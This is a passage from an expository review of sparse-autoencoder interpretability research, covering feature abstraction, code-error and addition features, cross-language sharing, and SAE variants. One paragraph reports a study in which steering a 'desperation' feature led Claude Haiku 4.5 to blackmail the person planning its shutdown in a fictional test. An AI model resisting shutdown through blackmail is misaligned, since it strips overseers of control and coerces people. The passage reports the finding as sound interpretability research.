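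Tian and colleagues reported much higher sensitivity in Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google. It averaged between 0.92 and 0.94 in dictionaries of about 65,000 features, and between 0.85 and 0.87 in dictionaries of about a million. Sensitivity also fell as dictionaries grew across seven types of SAE. When a feature missed a new text, the text was rarely a poor match for the feature. Human judges could not tell 79% of the missed texts from the feature's real examples, compared with 83% for a control set of real examples.

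The two studies used different models, but the gap is probably due mainly to the source of the test passages. Tian and colleagues imitated texts that already activated the feature, while Turner, Jermyn and Batson selected texts that matched its label. Both results make sense if a typical feature responds to something fairly consistent but narrower than its label. A feature labelled with an abstract concept may therefore respond to only part of that concept.

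### Errors in code

The code-error feature comes from the smallest dictionary. Templeton and colleagues tested it on short prompts, each meant to rule out a simpler explanation of what activates it.

They began with a Python function that should return `left + right` but has the second name misspelt as `rihgt`. The feature became active at the misspelling and stayed active almost continuously afterwards. To test whether it was specific to Python, they made the same mistake in C and in Scheme, a language that looks very different from either, and the feature was active in both. It was the only feature they found that spanned distant languages. Their features for elements of Python syntax carried over to some extent to related languages such as Java, but not to distant ones such as Haskell.

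The next prompt was a request in ordinary English for help with walking directions, and it included the words "turn rihgt". The feature did not activate. This control contains the same misspelling as before, so neither that string of letters nor typing errors in general can explain the earlier results.

The feature was also active on `1 / 0`, which contains no misspelling, so it does not respond only to misspelt names in code. The last test defined a function that prints a message n times and then called it with n set to −1. That value is bad only because the function uses it as a count, so a list of suspicious strings would not be enough to pick it out. In the wider text sample, the feature was active on code that writes past the end of an array, code that adds text to a number, and programs that exit with a failure code.

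The team then gave Sonnet a correct function for adding two numbers and steered it by setting the feature to three times its maximum. Sonnet produced a properly formatted Python error message, stating that one integer cannot be added to another, instead of the answer. When they gave it the misspelt function and set the feature to minus five times its maximum, Sonnet gave the answer that the function would have returned if the name had been right. When the prompt also ended with `>>>`, which marks a new line of code, Sonnet rewrote the function without the mistake. Templeton and colleagues note that this repair depended on details of the prompt.

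These tests rule out every explanation based on a single word or language. They are weaker evidence against the possibility that the feature anticipates an error message. The code prompts are all sessions in which someone types a command and the computer responds, so an error message often follows a mistake. The walking directions are not such a session, and the feature was inactive there. Steering the feature upwards produced an error message, as this explanation predicts, and steering it downwards removed one. The one-layer model's DNA feature similarly became active before any DNA had appeared.

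A mistake that causes no error message, such as a function called `add` that subtracts, would help to decide between the two accounts. Templeton and colleagues describe no test of this kind, but the call with −1 comes close, because Python runs it and prints nothing. The feature was still active, so either it responds to the bad value itself or Sonnet wrongly predicted an error. The error-message account also doesn't easily explain the repaired function, since suppressing a message doesn't obviously lead to correcting a spelling.

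The feature may anticipate error messages, but to do so the model would still have to detect something about whether the code will run. It would need to expect an error after an undefined name in Scheme and after a division by zero in Python, but not after a typo in a sentence.

Two other features from the paper respond to security topics in both text and images. One responds to code with security weaknesses, discussion of such weaknesses, and pictures of people bypassing security measures. The other responds to discussion of backdoors, which are hidden ways into a computer system, and to pictures of hidden cameras and of jewellery with a USB drive inside. Setting the first feature to five times its maximum led Sonnet to write a C program that reserved one byte too little memory for a piece of text, a classic security hole. A feature that only made computer security words more likely would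 probably not do this.

### Addition at one remove

The addition feature is active on the name of a function that adds and at the end of any function definition that performs addition. It is active on later uses of `bar` in the program when `bar` returns x + y, but not when `bar` returns x × y.

A plus sign earlier in the program could explain this, so the team tested two programs that both contain one. Both define `foo`, which adds, and `goo`, which multiplies. They differ only in that `bar` calls `foo` in the first program and `goo` in the second. The feature was active on `bar` only in the first program.

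This is probably the best evidence of depth in the paper. Programmers use `foo`, `goo` and `bar` as meaningless placeholder names, so nothing in the training text could have taught the model that `bar` goes with addition. The connection holds only in this program, which never states it directly. Association cannot explain this, though it could explain why a California feature is active after a mention of Kobe Bryant. The main weakness is that the paper shows only one such pair, with a single step between the two functions. It does not report whether the feature would still be active with a longer chain of calls, or with a function that adds without using a plus sign.

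For the steering test, the team asked Sonnet for the output of a program that multiplies 1 by 2. Sonnet normally answered 2 and explained the steps. With the addition feature set to five times its maximum, it answered 3 and then explained that the function returns the sum of its arguments. Sonnet gave the number before writing anything about a sum, so the answer did not simply follow from its earlier words. To get 3, later layers had to add the numbers in the prompt, which they could not have done if the feature only made words like "sum" more likely. The feature also ranked among the ten with the largest estimated effect when Sonnet worked through a program containing an addition.

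### Selection and forced activations

Templeton and colleagues chose these examples by hand, usually by writing a prompt about a concept, seeing which features were most active, and investigating the promising ones. A search through a million features can turn up one that fits a few prompts by luck, but that feature is unlikely to keep passing new tests and also steer the model in the expected direction. Luck is therefore a poor explanation for the code-error and addition features. Selection matters more when judging how typical the examples are. The team says it picked the bridge feature and the three presented with it because they were easy to interpret, and that these four are not representative. It also selected the images by hand, mostly from Wikimedia Commons.

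The paper's broadest comparison was between 100 random features and 100 random neurons. The features were easier to label than the neurons, and their labels better fitted the text that activated them. Single-word features are also easy to label, so this result does not show what share of the dictionary is abstract.

In the steering tests, Templeton and colleagues usually had to push a feature beyond its normal range to see an interesting effect. They suspect this is because related features are normally active together, while steering changes only one. Steering at about 100 times a feature's maximum made the model produce nonsense. Setting a feature below zero is even more unusual, since the encoder never produces a negative strength.

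The features outperformed a simpler steering method. For seven concepts, the team built a steering direction from one or two examples by subtracting the model's activity on text without the concept from its activity on text with it. For five of the seven, including code errors, the feature steered the model usefully and the simpler direction did not. The simpler method might have worked as well with more examples.

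The paper lists many limitations. The team had no independent way to judge how good a dictionary was. The SAE's training text contained no conversations in the format Sonnet uses with its users. Features spread across many layers may be impossible to interpret from a single layer. The team thought its dictionaries were probably orders of magnitude smaller than the full set of features, and that finding the rest by the same method would take more computing power than training Sonnet did. It also suspected that the model has many features for different kinds of code error, so the one it studied may not cover them all.

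### Attempts in other models

Sonnet is proprietary, and Anthropic did not disclose its size, so outside researchers have had to try similar experiments on open models, which are mostly much smaller. In *The Eiffel Tower Llama*, Louapre (2025) tried to recreate the bridge demonstration in Llama 3.1 8B, an 8-billion-parameter model from Meta. Louapre found one clear Eiffel Tower feature in the middle layer. Its highest activation in ordinary text was 4.77, and in each of the top examples it was strongest on "el", the last piece of "Eiffel". Those examples alone cannot show whether the feature represents the tower or its name.

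Steering worked only in a narrow range of strengths. At a strength of 8, Llama answered "Who are you?" by describing itself as a large metal structure. At 11, it answered the same question with repetitive gibberish, yet a request for business ideas needed a strength of 11 before the tower appeared. Above 20, or about four times the feature's maximum, nearly every answer was gibberish. Louapre could not explain how Sonnet had stayed coherent at ten times the maximum. Even after tuning, steering did worse than instructing the model to mention the Eiffel Tower in every answer. This result matters more for steering's usefulness as a tool than for whether the feature represents the tower, because an instruction can work well without being evidence about a particular feature.

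The code-error results have been harder to match. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful for Java Function Bug Detection?*, Melo, Mamede and colleagues (2025) trained classifiers on SAE features from GPT-2 Small and Gemma 2B to tell faulty Java functions from their corrected versions. They measured performance with F1, a score from 0 to 1 that combines the share of faulty functions caught with the share of flagged functions that were faulty. The best score was 0.89, on a collection of only 90 bugs, a fifth of which they kept for testing. On 162 bugs that researchers had inserted, the best score was 0.67. Half of the functions were faulty, so calling every function faulty would also score 0.67.

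These classifiers combined many features, so they could perform well even if no single feature responded specifically to errors. One feature that Melo and colleagues present was most active where the code joined pieces of a web address, which both the faulty and the corrected version do. It may respond to code where bugs are common, whether or not a bug is present.

In *Mechanistic Interpretability of Code Correctness in LLMs via Sparse Autoencoders*, Tahimic and Cheng (2025) looked for single features whose activity differed between the simple Python problems that Gemma 2 2B solved and the ones it failed. They recorded the features just before the model began to write. The best predictor of failure flagged 98.5% of the failures, and 70.3% of the problems it flagged were failures, which gives an F1 of 0.821. But if 70% of the programs failed, flagging every problem would score 0.82. On a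 measure that does not reward flagging every problem, the feature scored about 0.6, compared with 0.5 for guessing.

Steering with a different feature, chosen to promote correct code, fixed 4.04% of the wrong programs and broke 14.66% of the correct ones. When Tahimic and Cheng removed that feature's direction from the model's weights, 83.6% of the previously correct programs failed, compared with 19.0% for a control direction. The model often wrote only comments or nothing. The direction therefore seems to be needed for writing any code, which is different from representing whether code is correct.

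Both studies used much smaller models than the Sonnet tests did. Tahimic and Cheng's features also predict a mistake that the model has not yet made, while Sonnet's feature responds to one already in the text. Neither study shows whether another large model has a feature like Sonnet's.

Work on newer Claude models has made feature labels look less reliable. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) describes two features that are active on text about the colour green and promote words for green. When the prompt asked for the colour of grass, suppressing one feature changed the answer from green to red, while suppressing the other had no effect. But when the prompt asked for the code that web designers use for green, suppressing the second feature changed the answer to the code for blue.

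To see how common this problem is, the team collected ten groups of three to five similar-looking features, only one of which changed the model's answer when suppressed. It asked Claude Opus 4.7 to rank the features in each group by how likely they were to be the one that changed the answer. On a scale where 0 is a perfect ranking and 0.5 is chance, Opus scored 0.457 when it saw only the texts that most activated each feature. Its score improved to 0.446 when it also saw the tokens each feature promotes, and to 0.355 when it was also shown which later features each one connects to. The team chose features that were hard to tell apart, so labels will usually do better than this, but two features with the same label can still affect the model's answer differently.

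Anthropic used the same method to study several features in Claude Haiku 4.5 that all seemed to be about desperation. The team tested them in a fictional scenario in which an AI assistant learns that it will be shut down and could blackmail the person responsible. Haiku normally recognises the scenario as a test and refuses to take part. Strengthening one of the features led it to blackmail, but strengthening any of the others did not. Based on the later features each one connects to, the team thinks the effective feature is for acting on desperation and the others are for discussing it. If so, the model separates two things that people describe in much the same words. The team presents this as an early result, and it rests on a single scenario.

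## Do features become more abstract with layer and model size?

Within a model, the most abstract features tend to be in the middle layers. Several groups have found this pattern in models of very different sizes. There is much less evidence that larger models have more abstract features, and it comes mainly from a comparison of two Claude models and a count across three open models.

Bricken and colleagues studied features just before the output of a one-layer transformer, while Templeton and colleagues studied features in the middle of Claude 3 Sonnet, a far larger model. Comparing their results can't separate the effect of layer from the effect of model size, because both differ between the two studies.

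### An eight-layer model

In research notes from January 2024, Anthropic described features from the MLP layers of an eight-layer transformer. Those in the last layer looked much like the one-layer model's features. They were active in simple situations, often on single tokens, and promoted plausible next tokens. Earlier layers had more abstract features, including some for strong negative emotion, which Bricken and colleagues had not clearly found in the one-layer model. The team's impression was that layers 4 to 6 had the most high-level features. (Layer numbers start at 0, so layer 7 is the last.)

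| Layer | Examples of what features respond to |
|---|---|
| 2 | "I" in prose about sex or romance |
| 3 | The colon in news headings |
| 4 | Causes of death; "called" spoken in anger |
| 5 | Body language; the comma between an "if" clause and its result |
| 6 | Conflicts between people; descriptions of physical spaces |
| 7 | Hebrew; LaTeX; commas in emotional passages |

Even the middle layers have many token-in-context features, which respond to one token in a certain kind of passage. They make up five of the eight layer 4 examples in the notes, but only one of the nine layer 6 examples. Most of the layer 7 examples cover a whole language or format, so they are broad but not abstract, like the one-layer model's Arabic and DNA features.

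The team was searching for features relevant to safety, which is probably why so many of those it found concern violence and emotion. It did not carefully count how common each kind of feature was, and it compared its labels to a biologist's field notes. A search like this can show that the middle layers contain abstract features, but it is weak evidence that such features are more common there. The resemblance between the two models' last layers is more informative, because it suggests that a feature's position in the network matters whatever the model's size.

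### A census of single-token features

Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*, replaced impressions with counts. An earlier version of the work, *Single-Token Features as Extreme Monosemanticity*, covered 3.5 million features in five models, and the later one covers 3.9 million in six. For each feature, the team took the 20 tokens that activate it most and applied three rules:

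- The second-highest activation must be at least 30% below the highest.
- At least 60% of the 20 tokens must be the same word, ignoring capital letters and endings.
- The token must be a complete word, not a fragment.

One feature that passes, from the 124-million-parameter model GPT-2 Small, is active on "follow", "Follows", "followed" and "following".

The rules are so strict that a feature that responded equally strongly to "follow" and "follows" would fail the first one. Dropping the third rule raises the count in GPT-2 Small from 364 to 4,227. The counts are therefore more useful for comparing layers and models than for estimating how many features are shallow.

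In GPT-2 Small, 331 of the 364 single-token features (91%) are in layer 0. Layer 1 has 17, and no later layer has more than four. Cho and colleagues think this is because layer 0 represents each token's identity before attention brings in information from other positions.

The earlier version presented this concentration as a general finding, but the later one describes it as specific to the model. In Gemma 2 2B, Cho and colleagues found 82 single-token features in layer 0 and between 99 and 157 in each of the next eleven layers. However, they used a different method for this count, which compares a feature's direction with the model's vectors for individual tokens. It can select only features that score in the top 1% of their layer on one measure, so a layer with 16,384 features can contribute at most 164. This method would have given fairly similar counts across layers even if Gemma's single-token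 features were concentrated in layer 0, so the concentration is established only for GPT-2 Small.

The share of single-token features also falls as models get larger:

| Model | Parameters | Single-token share | Dictionary features per residual stream dimension |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 124 million | 1.48% | 32 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 2 billion | 0.47% | 7 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 9 billion | 0.14% | 5 |

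Dictionary size probably explains part of the drop. Even in GPT-2 Small, the share is only 0.8% when the dictionary has four features per dimension. The two Gemma models make a cleaner comparison because they share a tokeniser and their dictionaries are the same size.

The shares may not be on the same scale, though. Cho and colleagues say they divide a model's total count by the number of features in one layer. Gemma 2 2B's 0.47% would then mean about 77 features in the whole model, fewer than the 82 they list for layer 0 alone.

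In the trends Cho and colleagues fitted, the share of features they classed as "concept" features fell as models grew, as did the share of single-token features. Each tenfold increase in parameters reduced the single-token share to about 31% of its previous value and the concept share to about 49%. Only the share of polysemantic features, which respond to a mixture of tokens, held steady or rose slightly. A fall in single-token features therefore would not show that abstract features had become more common. The team acknowledges that three models are too few to establish any of these trends.

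The choice of dictionary can matter more than model size. Single-token features were 46 times as common in Gemma 2 9B as in Llama 3.1 8B, a model of similar size whose dictionaries came from a different group. A conversion step had altered the activations in the Llama dictionaries, so the first method found almost no single-token features there, while the second method found 2,872.

### Translation as a test

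Single-token counts only measure the least abstract features. Token entropy isn't a reliable measure of highly abstract ones, so researchers can instead check whether the same features are active on a text and its translation. This test is imperfect because numbers and punctuation can stay the same in translation, and a feature could respond to a list of equivalent words in several languages.

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, used this test on Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic. They took paragraphs on a wide range of topics, with French and Chinese translations, and recorded which features were active anywhere in each version. To compare two versions, they divided the number of features active in both by the number active in either. For example, if 100 features are active in English, 100 in French and 50 in both,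 the overlap is 50 out of 150, or one third. As a baseline, they compared unrelated paragraphs in the same two languages.

Features at the beginning and end of Haiku were highly specific to one language, while those in the middle overlapped more across languages. Haiku also had more overlap than a smaller model. The increase was especially large between Chinese and either English or French, which don't share an alphabet that could account for the overlap. According to Anthropic's summary, *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model*, the proportion of features shared between languages is more than twice as high in Haiku as in the smaller model.

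This is the most direct evidence that abstraction increases with size, but it comes from one pair of models. The measure is also sensitive to text length. In September 2025, Anthropic reported that overlap rises as the samples get longer, which could have been mostly due to stray activations. To test this, the team compared single sentences from paired English and French paragraphs. The last sentences overlapped more than the first, whereas in unrelated paragraphs they overlapped less. Stray activations should not produce this pattern, and the team concluded that the model builds a richer representation as it processes more text.

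### Swapping the concept and the language

The overlap test shows which features are active, but not whether the model uses them. To investigate this, Lindsey and colleagues asked Haiku for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. For each prompt, they made an attribution graph, which maps how features influenced one another and the output. In all three languages, features for smallness and for opposites led to features for largeness. Other features tracked the language of the prompt and helped select the right word.

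Of the 27 features in the groups the team considered multilingual, 20 were active on all three prompts, but only 10 were influential enough to appear in all three simplified graphs.

The team then replaced one part of the computation at a time:

- When they replaced the features for opposites with features for synonyms, Haiku gave a synonym of "small" in the language of the prompt.
- When they replaced the features for smallness with features for heat, it gave the opposite of "hot" in the language of the prompt.
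- When they replaced the features that track the language, it gave the same answer in a different language.

The synonym and heat features came from English prompts, but they also worked in French and Chinese. Features for English words would be unlikely to do this, so the later layers must be using something the languages have in common. The synonym swap required an unnaturally high activation, six times the features' usual level, though the effect began to appear at about four times. This threshold was similar in all three languages.

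These prompts are among the roughly one quarter of those tried for which Lindsey and colleagues say the method gives them satisfying insight. Many other features in the graphs seemed to respond only to the words "small" and "hot", so the model was using word-level features alongside the abstract ones. The features for saying "large" often had stronger direct effects on English words than on French or Chinese ones, so the team described English as the default output.

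### Grammar in 23 languages

The same kind of sharing occurs with grammar, where a list of equivalent words is a less plausible explanation. Brinkmann, Wendler and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Share Representations of Latent Grammatical Concepts*, studied the middle layer of two 8-billion-parameter models, Llama 3 and Aya 23. For each language, they trained separate simple classifiers to detect properties such as tense, gender and number from the model's activations. They then found the 32 features that most influenced each classifier.

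Different languages shared up to half of these features for the same grammatical property. One feature was among the most influential in all 15 languages that have grammatical gender. Ablating every feature that mattered in at least two languages reduced the Llama classifiers' average performance to 61%, close to chance. Ablating only the most widely shared quarter of those features reduced it to 64%, so a fairly small group accounts for most of the drop.

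A classifier can use information that the model itself does not use, so the team also steered the model while it translated sentences. Changing one feature was often enough to switch a translation from, for example, the present tense to the past, and it rarely affected other grammatical properties. For some properties, one feature was often not enough, and some interventions produced degenerate text. Features with a strong effect on a classifier did not always have a similar effect on what the model wrote.

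Brinkmann and colleagues tested one layer and one model size, so their results show that such features exist, but not at which layers or model sizes they are most common. They did vary the training data, and the overlap was largely the same in Llama, whose training text was over 90% English, and in Aya, which was built to support 23 languages.

### Replications and dissent in 2026

Later work mostly supports the middle-layer pattern. *When Safety Speaks a Language* (2026) found that, in every model tested, different languages shared almost no features for harmful and harmless requests in the early layers, and that sharing rose sharply in the middle. *Qwen-Scope* (2026) found the same for features related to toxic text, though some pairs of languages shared many more than others. The pattern also appears in individual neurons, not just SAE features. In the English and Finnish models of *On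 the limited utility of parallel data for learning shared multilingual representations* (2026), the share of neurons that were language-agnostic peaked at close to 60% in layers 14 and 15.

*Discovering Cross-Language Reasoning Invariance in LLMs with Geometry-Invariant Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports exceptions. Feature sharing in Qwen models rose steadily with depth instead of peaking in the middle. Gemma models already shared about 90% of their features without the paper's new training method, and Llama models differed from both. Someone comparing a small model from one family with a large one from another could therefore mistake a difference between families for an effect of size.

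*How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* (2026) found that in Gemma 3 27B, a text's script had the largest effect on the features, followed by its wording, its language and finally its meaning. The order was the same in a dictionary 16 times larger. This complicates the claim that features become more abstract as models grow, because it shows that a fairly large model can have features that depend more on a text's form than on its content. It doesn't contradict Lindsey and colleagues, who tested whether translations share more features than unrelated texts do, not whether meaning has the largest effect.

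The other main objection is that a feature can be active in several languages without having the same function in each. In *Recurrence Is Not Enough*, Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) looked for features that start the process of translating. In Gemma 2 2B, they found 22 that were regularly active at the relevant points in prompts across four combinations of languages. If a feature does start translation, doubling its activation should improve the output and ablating it should make the output worse. Only one of the 22 consistently passed both tests. The same search in Gemma 3 4B also happened to find 22 candidates, one of which passed. The two successful features continued to work in nearly all of 23 language settings.

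The features that failed may still do something else. Ablating one of them in Gemma 3 lowered the translation score by 10 to 20 points in the four original settings, but doubling it also lowered the score. The feature clearly affects the model's output, but it doesn't act as a switch for translation. Counts of features active in several languages are therefore likely to overstate how much of the computation is shared.

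### Why the middle layers?

A model reads and outputs tokens, so its first and last layers have to deal with particular words. Many words are split into several tokens, and the early layers have to combine these before later layers can use the word's meaning. *Inside the LLM Word Factory* (Busigin and Pinter, 2026) traced this process for English words in Llama 2 7B to layer 1. Attention carries information from the earlier tokens of a word to the last one, and the MLP combines it with the information already there. Lindsey and colleagues saw something similar in Haiku, where the pieces of the French word "contraire" ("opposite") together activated multilingual features.

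Near the output, the model has to turn an idea such as largeness into one word in one language. Features in the last layer can only affect the logits, which would explain why the last layer of the eight-layer model looked so much like the one-layer model, whose features have the same limit. In the one-layer model, a single MLP layer has to both read the input and choose the next token, with no layers in between.

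Several findings fit this account. *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs* (2024) examined 11 models and found that the MLP layers contribute most to the residual stream shortly before the output. Cho and colleagues ablated single-token features in Gemma 2 2B. Ablations in the last quarter of the layers lowered the logit of the feature's own token about 13 times as much as ablations in the first quarter, but the early ablations disrupted the layers that followed about seven times as much as the late ones. This suggests that single-token features mainly supply information to later layers when they occur early in the model, and mainly affect the choice of token when they occur late.

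If the middle layers represent meaning in a form common to all languages, as this account holds, translation quality should depend on how well the model handles each language separately, and the particular pairing should matter little. Brinton, Brinkmann and colleagues (2026), in *The Interlingua Hypothesis*, tested this with 18 languages in Llama 3.1 8B. The model's scores on knowledge questions in the two languages explained 73.9% of the variation in translation quality, and adding a term for the interaction between the scores raised this only to 74.1%. This is a correlation, but the pairing would probably have mattered more if the model used separate mechanisms for each pair of languages.

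The layer at which the languages converge varies between models. *Alignment without Transfer* (2026) compared models whose tokenisers were built for different numbers of languages. English and German texts first reached a high level of alignment in layer 13 with a tokeniser for 419 languages, and in layer 10 with a tokeniser for only two. A tokeniser for fewer languages can keep more of their words whole, so the early layers may have fewer word fragments to combine.

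### What else changes with model size?

Larger models usually learn from more text, and features become more abstract during training even when the model's size stays the same. Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025), in *Crosscoding Through Time*, compared versions of Pythia 1B, a model with a billion parameters, saved at different points in training. They used a crosscoder, a relative of the SAE that learns one dictionary for several versions of a model. After 1 billion tokens of training, the features that mattered for grammar included one for any word ending in "-ans". After 286 billion tokens, they included features for prepositions and for nouns formed from verbs. Some of these appeared after the model's accuracy on the grammar tests had stopped improving.

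The same team found that features of BLOOM 1B, a multilingual model, overlapped more between languages late in training. But most of the overlap between Hindi and the other languages came from features for punctuation and brackets, so a feature that works across scripts may still be shallow.

Models can develop similar representations of two languages without learning them together. *Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training* (2026) compared models that had each learned a single language, and found that their representations became more alike as the training data increased from 5 to 1,000 megabytes. If a larger model shows more overlap between languages, some of that overlap may therefore come from training on more text.

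The choice of dictionary and site also complicates comparisons across layers and model sizes. A larger dictionary may split one multilingual feature into separate features for each language, which would make the model look less abstract. An MLP layer's output contains only what that layer adds, while the residual stream also carries information about words from earlier layers. Layer numbers can mislead too, since layer 6 is near the end of an eight-layer model but in the first quarter of Gemma 2 2B. The text used also matters. Ma and colleagues found that the degree to which Gemma 3 features concentrate on a few tokens varies with both the layer and the dataset.

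To isolate the effect of size, researchers would need models of several sizes trained on the same text with the same tokeniser. They would also need to compare layers at the same relative depth and check that the result held across several dictionary sizes. None of the comparisons of model size above meets all these conditions.

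## Does the extraction method favour word-level features?

Standard SAEs favour word-level features because their loss rewards reconstructing the current token. If an SAE learns many features for "the", this may therefore reveal more about the SAE than about the model. Several groups have modified SAEs to correct for this, and report either fewer single-token features or more features that track a passage's subject. It is less clear whether the new features reflect conceptual understanding or are just broader than single-token features.

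*Temporal Sparse Autoencoders* (Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues, 2025) points out that one public SAE has dozens of features whose labels mention the word "the". Bhalla and colleagues think it more plausible that SAEs are biased towards shallow patterns than that language models are only sophisticated next-token predictors with no deeper structure to find.

### Common tokens dominate the error

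An SAE is trained on activations, one for each token of text. Dooms and Wilhelm (2025), in *Tokenized SAEs*, point out that this data is unbalanced, because certain words and short phrases recur constantly while any particular wider context is rare. According to a forum post on the same work, also called *Tokenized SAEs*, about 2,000 short sequences in a collection of web text could appear in an SAE's training data over a million times as often as an arbitrary one.

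Suppose a dictionary has room for one more feature. In this invented example, a feature for "the" would cut the reconstruction error by 0.1 on 5% of tokens, an average of 0.005 per token. A feature for sarcasm would cut it by 1 on 0.1% of tokens, an average of 0.001 per token. Training favours the feature for "the", although the sarcasm feature removes ten times as much error on each token where it is active. The sparsity penalty may add to the problem, since Ma and colleagues prove that it can favour stable cues.

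The current token also makes up a large part of each activation. Dooms and Wilhelm compared activations from about 38,000 passages with the activations a model produces when it reads a single token alone. In every layer and model they tested, including Gemma 2B, the closest match in the vocabulary was the passage's own last token, or a near-identical one, over 20% of the time.

So the model's activations do contain a lot of word-level information, and the SAE's features reflect that accurately. But the forum post also reports that the model predicts less well when its real activation is replaced with one rebuilt from only the last few tokens. The wider context therefore matters to the model's output, even though leaving it out adds little to the squared error that the SAE minimises.

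Dooms and Wilhelm looked for the consequences in a public SAE for GPT-2 Small. They estimate that 35% to 45% of its features reconstruct common single tokens and almost 70% reconstruct common pairs (one feature can do both). In layer 8, 76% of features were active on at least one token when the model read it alone. They found more interesting behaviour in the minority of features that responded to none of the 212,000 most common sequences of up to six tokens.

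### A lookup table for the current token

If the SAE wastes features on rebuilding tokens, one remedy is to supply the token's contribution separately. Dooms and Wilhelm add a lookup table to the decoder:

x̂ = b + Σ fᵢdᵢ + L(t)

Here t is the current token and L(t) is a vector learned for each token in the vocabulary. Training starts each vector from the activations the model produces for that token alone. The encoder stays the same. Because the vector for "the" already covers most of what that token contributes, a feature that only reconstructs "the" no longer reduces the error by much.

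In GPT-2 Small, a tokenized SAE reconstructed activations as well as an ordinary one while using about 25% fewer active features. It also reached the ordinary SAE's final quality six to ten times faster. In layer 12 of Pythia 1.4B, a larger open model, replacing the activations with an ordinary SAE's reconstruction raised the model's prediction loss by 7.6%, compared with 4.5% for a tokenized SAE. Dooms and Wilhelm trained these SAEs only briefly, on 70 million tokens.

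The table adds about 50,000 vectors to a dictionary of about 12,000 features, and a commenter on the forum post asked whether the extra vectors explain the gain. The authors replied that a tokenized SAE with about 6,000 features beat an ordinary SAE with about 49,000, and that the two have roughly the same number of vectors once the table is counted. The ordinary SAE had trained on only 130 million tokens and was still improving, so the comparison is only suggestive.

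Better reconstruction does not establish that an SAE's features capture deeper meaning. To test this, Dooms and Wilhelm scored 20 features from each of five SAEs on a scale from 1 (single tokens) to 5 (deep meaning), without knowing which SAE each feature came from.

| SAE for GPT-2 Small, layer 8 | Without lookup table | With lookup table |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 1.1 | 2.9 |
| Keeps only the k strongest features | 1.7 | 3.0 |
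| Public SAE | 2.5 | – |

The public SAE scored 2.5 even without a lookup table, so the other two ordinary SAEs may have been unusually shallow. Dooms and Wilhelm urge caution because their samples are small.

Of the first 25 features they list from one tokenized SAE, only one follows an overall theme, the storylines of films. Most of the others respond to parts of words, pairs of words or short patterns such as a number followed by "feet", so removing the shallowest features mainly made room for slightly less shallow ones. This makes sense, because the table covers only single tokens, and common pairs and triples of tokens are over-represented too.

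The forum post also describes going further and removing the current token's direction from the encoder's input. A Golden Gate Bridge feature is normally active on "Golden", "Gate" and "Bridge" when the earlier words fit. Without the token directions, such features tended not to activate directly. An abstract feature may therefore depend partly on word-level information, and a method that removes this information can lose the concept too.

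Among the objections Dooms and Wilhelm raise to their own method are that token information might matter less in larger models and that a wide enough dictionary has room for both word-level and abstract features. They reply that token information remains prominent in the later layers of Gemma 2B, and that most researchers use dictionaries of about 25,000 features. The second reply does not apply to Sonnet's far larger dictionaries, which did include abstract features. But extra width doesn't remove the bias. In the public dictionaries Dooms and Wilhelm compared, each feature responded to fewer tokens in the wider ones.

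### Context that the loss ignores

A standard SAE's loss is a sum of separate terms, one for each token. *Priors in Time* (Lubana, Rager and colleagues, 2025) shows that this loss assumes the concepts at one token are independent of those at the token before. Minimising the sum is equivalent to maximising a product of separate probabilities, and probabilities multiply in this way only when events are independent. The loss also assumes that a text needs about as many active features at its start as at its end.

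Neither assumption fits the models they studied. Activations became more complex as a text went on, and the 500 activations before a given one could account for up to 80% of its variance. That figure reflects repeated words as well as abstract content, since common words usually recur several times within 500 activations. But it shows how much neighbouring activations have in common, and the SAE's loss does not reward representing what they share.

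In *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders*, Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik (2026) provide more direct evidence that standard SAEs miss some of this. Using standard SAEs for Pythia 160M and Gemma 2 2B, they measured how long each model's activations kept pointing in a feature's direction after the feature had been active. The signal faded more slowly in real documents than in documents assembled from unrelated sentences.

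They then added features' strengths from earlier tokens to the reconstruction. This removed part of the SAE's error, but only when the earlier strengths came from the real document. A standard SAE therefore fails to reconstruct some information about the wider text. That information may not be abstract, because a document's style or typical vocabulary would also persist from token to token.

### Rewarding features that persist

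Bhalla and colleagues' Temporal SAE tries to capture meaning by assuming that it changes slowly. In a sentence about photosynthesis, a feature for plant biology should stay active throughout, while a feature for plural nouns should come and go. The method reserves 20% of the dictionary for high-level features and trains with three terms:

loss = ‖x − x̂_high‖² + ‖x − x̂‖² + α × contrast

The first term asks the high-level features to rebuild the activation by themselves as well as they can. The second asks the whole dictionary to rebuild it, so the remaining features learn what the high-level ones leave out. The third compares the high-level features at a token, z(t), with those at the token before, z(t−1). Its main part, averaged over the tokens in a training batch, is:

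−log [exp s(z(t), z(t−1)) / Σⱼ exp s(z(t), zⱼ(t−1))]

Here s is cosine similarity, and the sum runs over the preceding tokens of all the examples in the batch. The term is small when a token's high-level features resemble those of the token before it more than those of the other preceding tokens. Without the comparison to other examples, the SAE could make neighbouring tokens' features similar by keeping the same features active on every text. A mirrored term matches each preceding token to the token that follows it.

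Bhalla and colleagues compared this SAE with two others on Pythia 160M and Gemma 2 2B. One was a BatchTopK SAE, which keeps only the strongest features, about 20 per token on average. The other was a Matryoshka SAE, which uses the two reconstruction terms without the contrast. In Gemma, all three explained 75% or 76% of the variance and had the same average auto-interpretability score, 0.83.

The SAEs differed when the team trained simple classifiers on their features to identify an exam question's subject, which question a token came from, and the token's part of speech. The Temporal SAE did much better than the others at identifying the subject and the question, and about as well on part of speech. Its features also steered Gemma more reliably. At a very high strength, one of its medical features still produced a plausible case report, while the Matryoshka counterpart produced a long run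 of digits. However, steering forces a feature on at every token, which Bhalla and colleagues note is closer to normal for a feature trained to stay active. The steering advantage could therefore come from persistence alone.

In one variation, they compared each token with a random earlier token instead of the one just before it. Accuracy at identifying the question rose by 0.11, but accuracy fell by 0.02 on the question's subject and by 0.10 on part of speech. This suggests that strengthening the contrast term's reward for long-range consistency helped the features recognise a particular passage but not represent what it was about.

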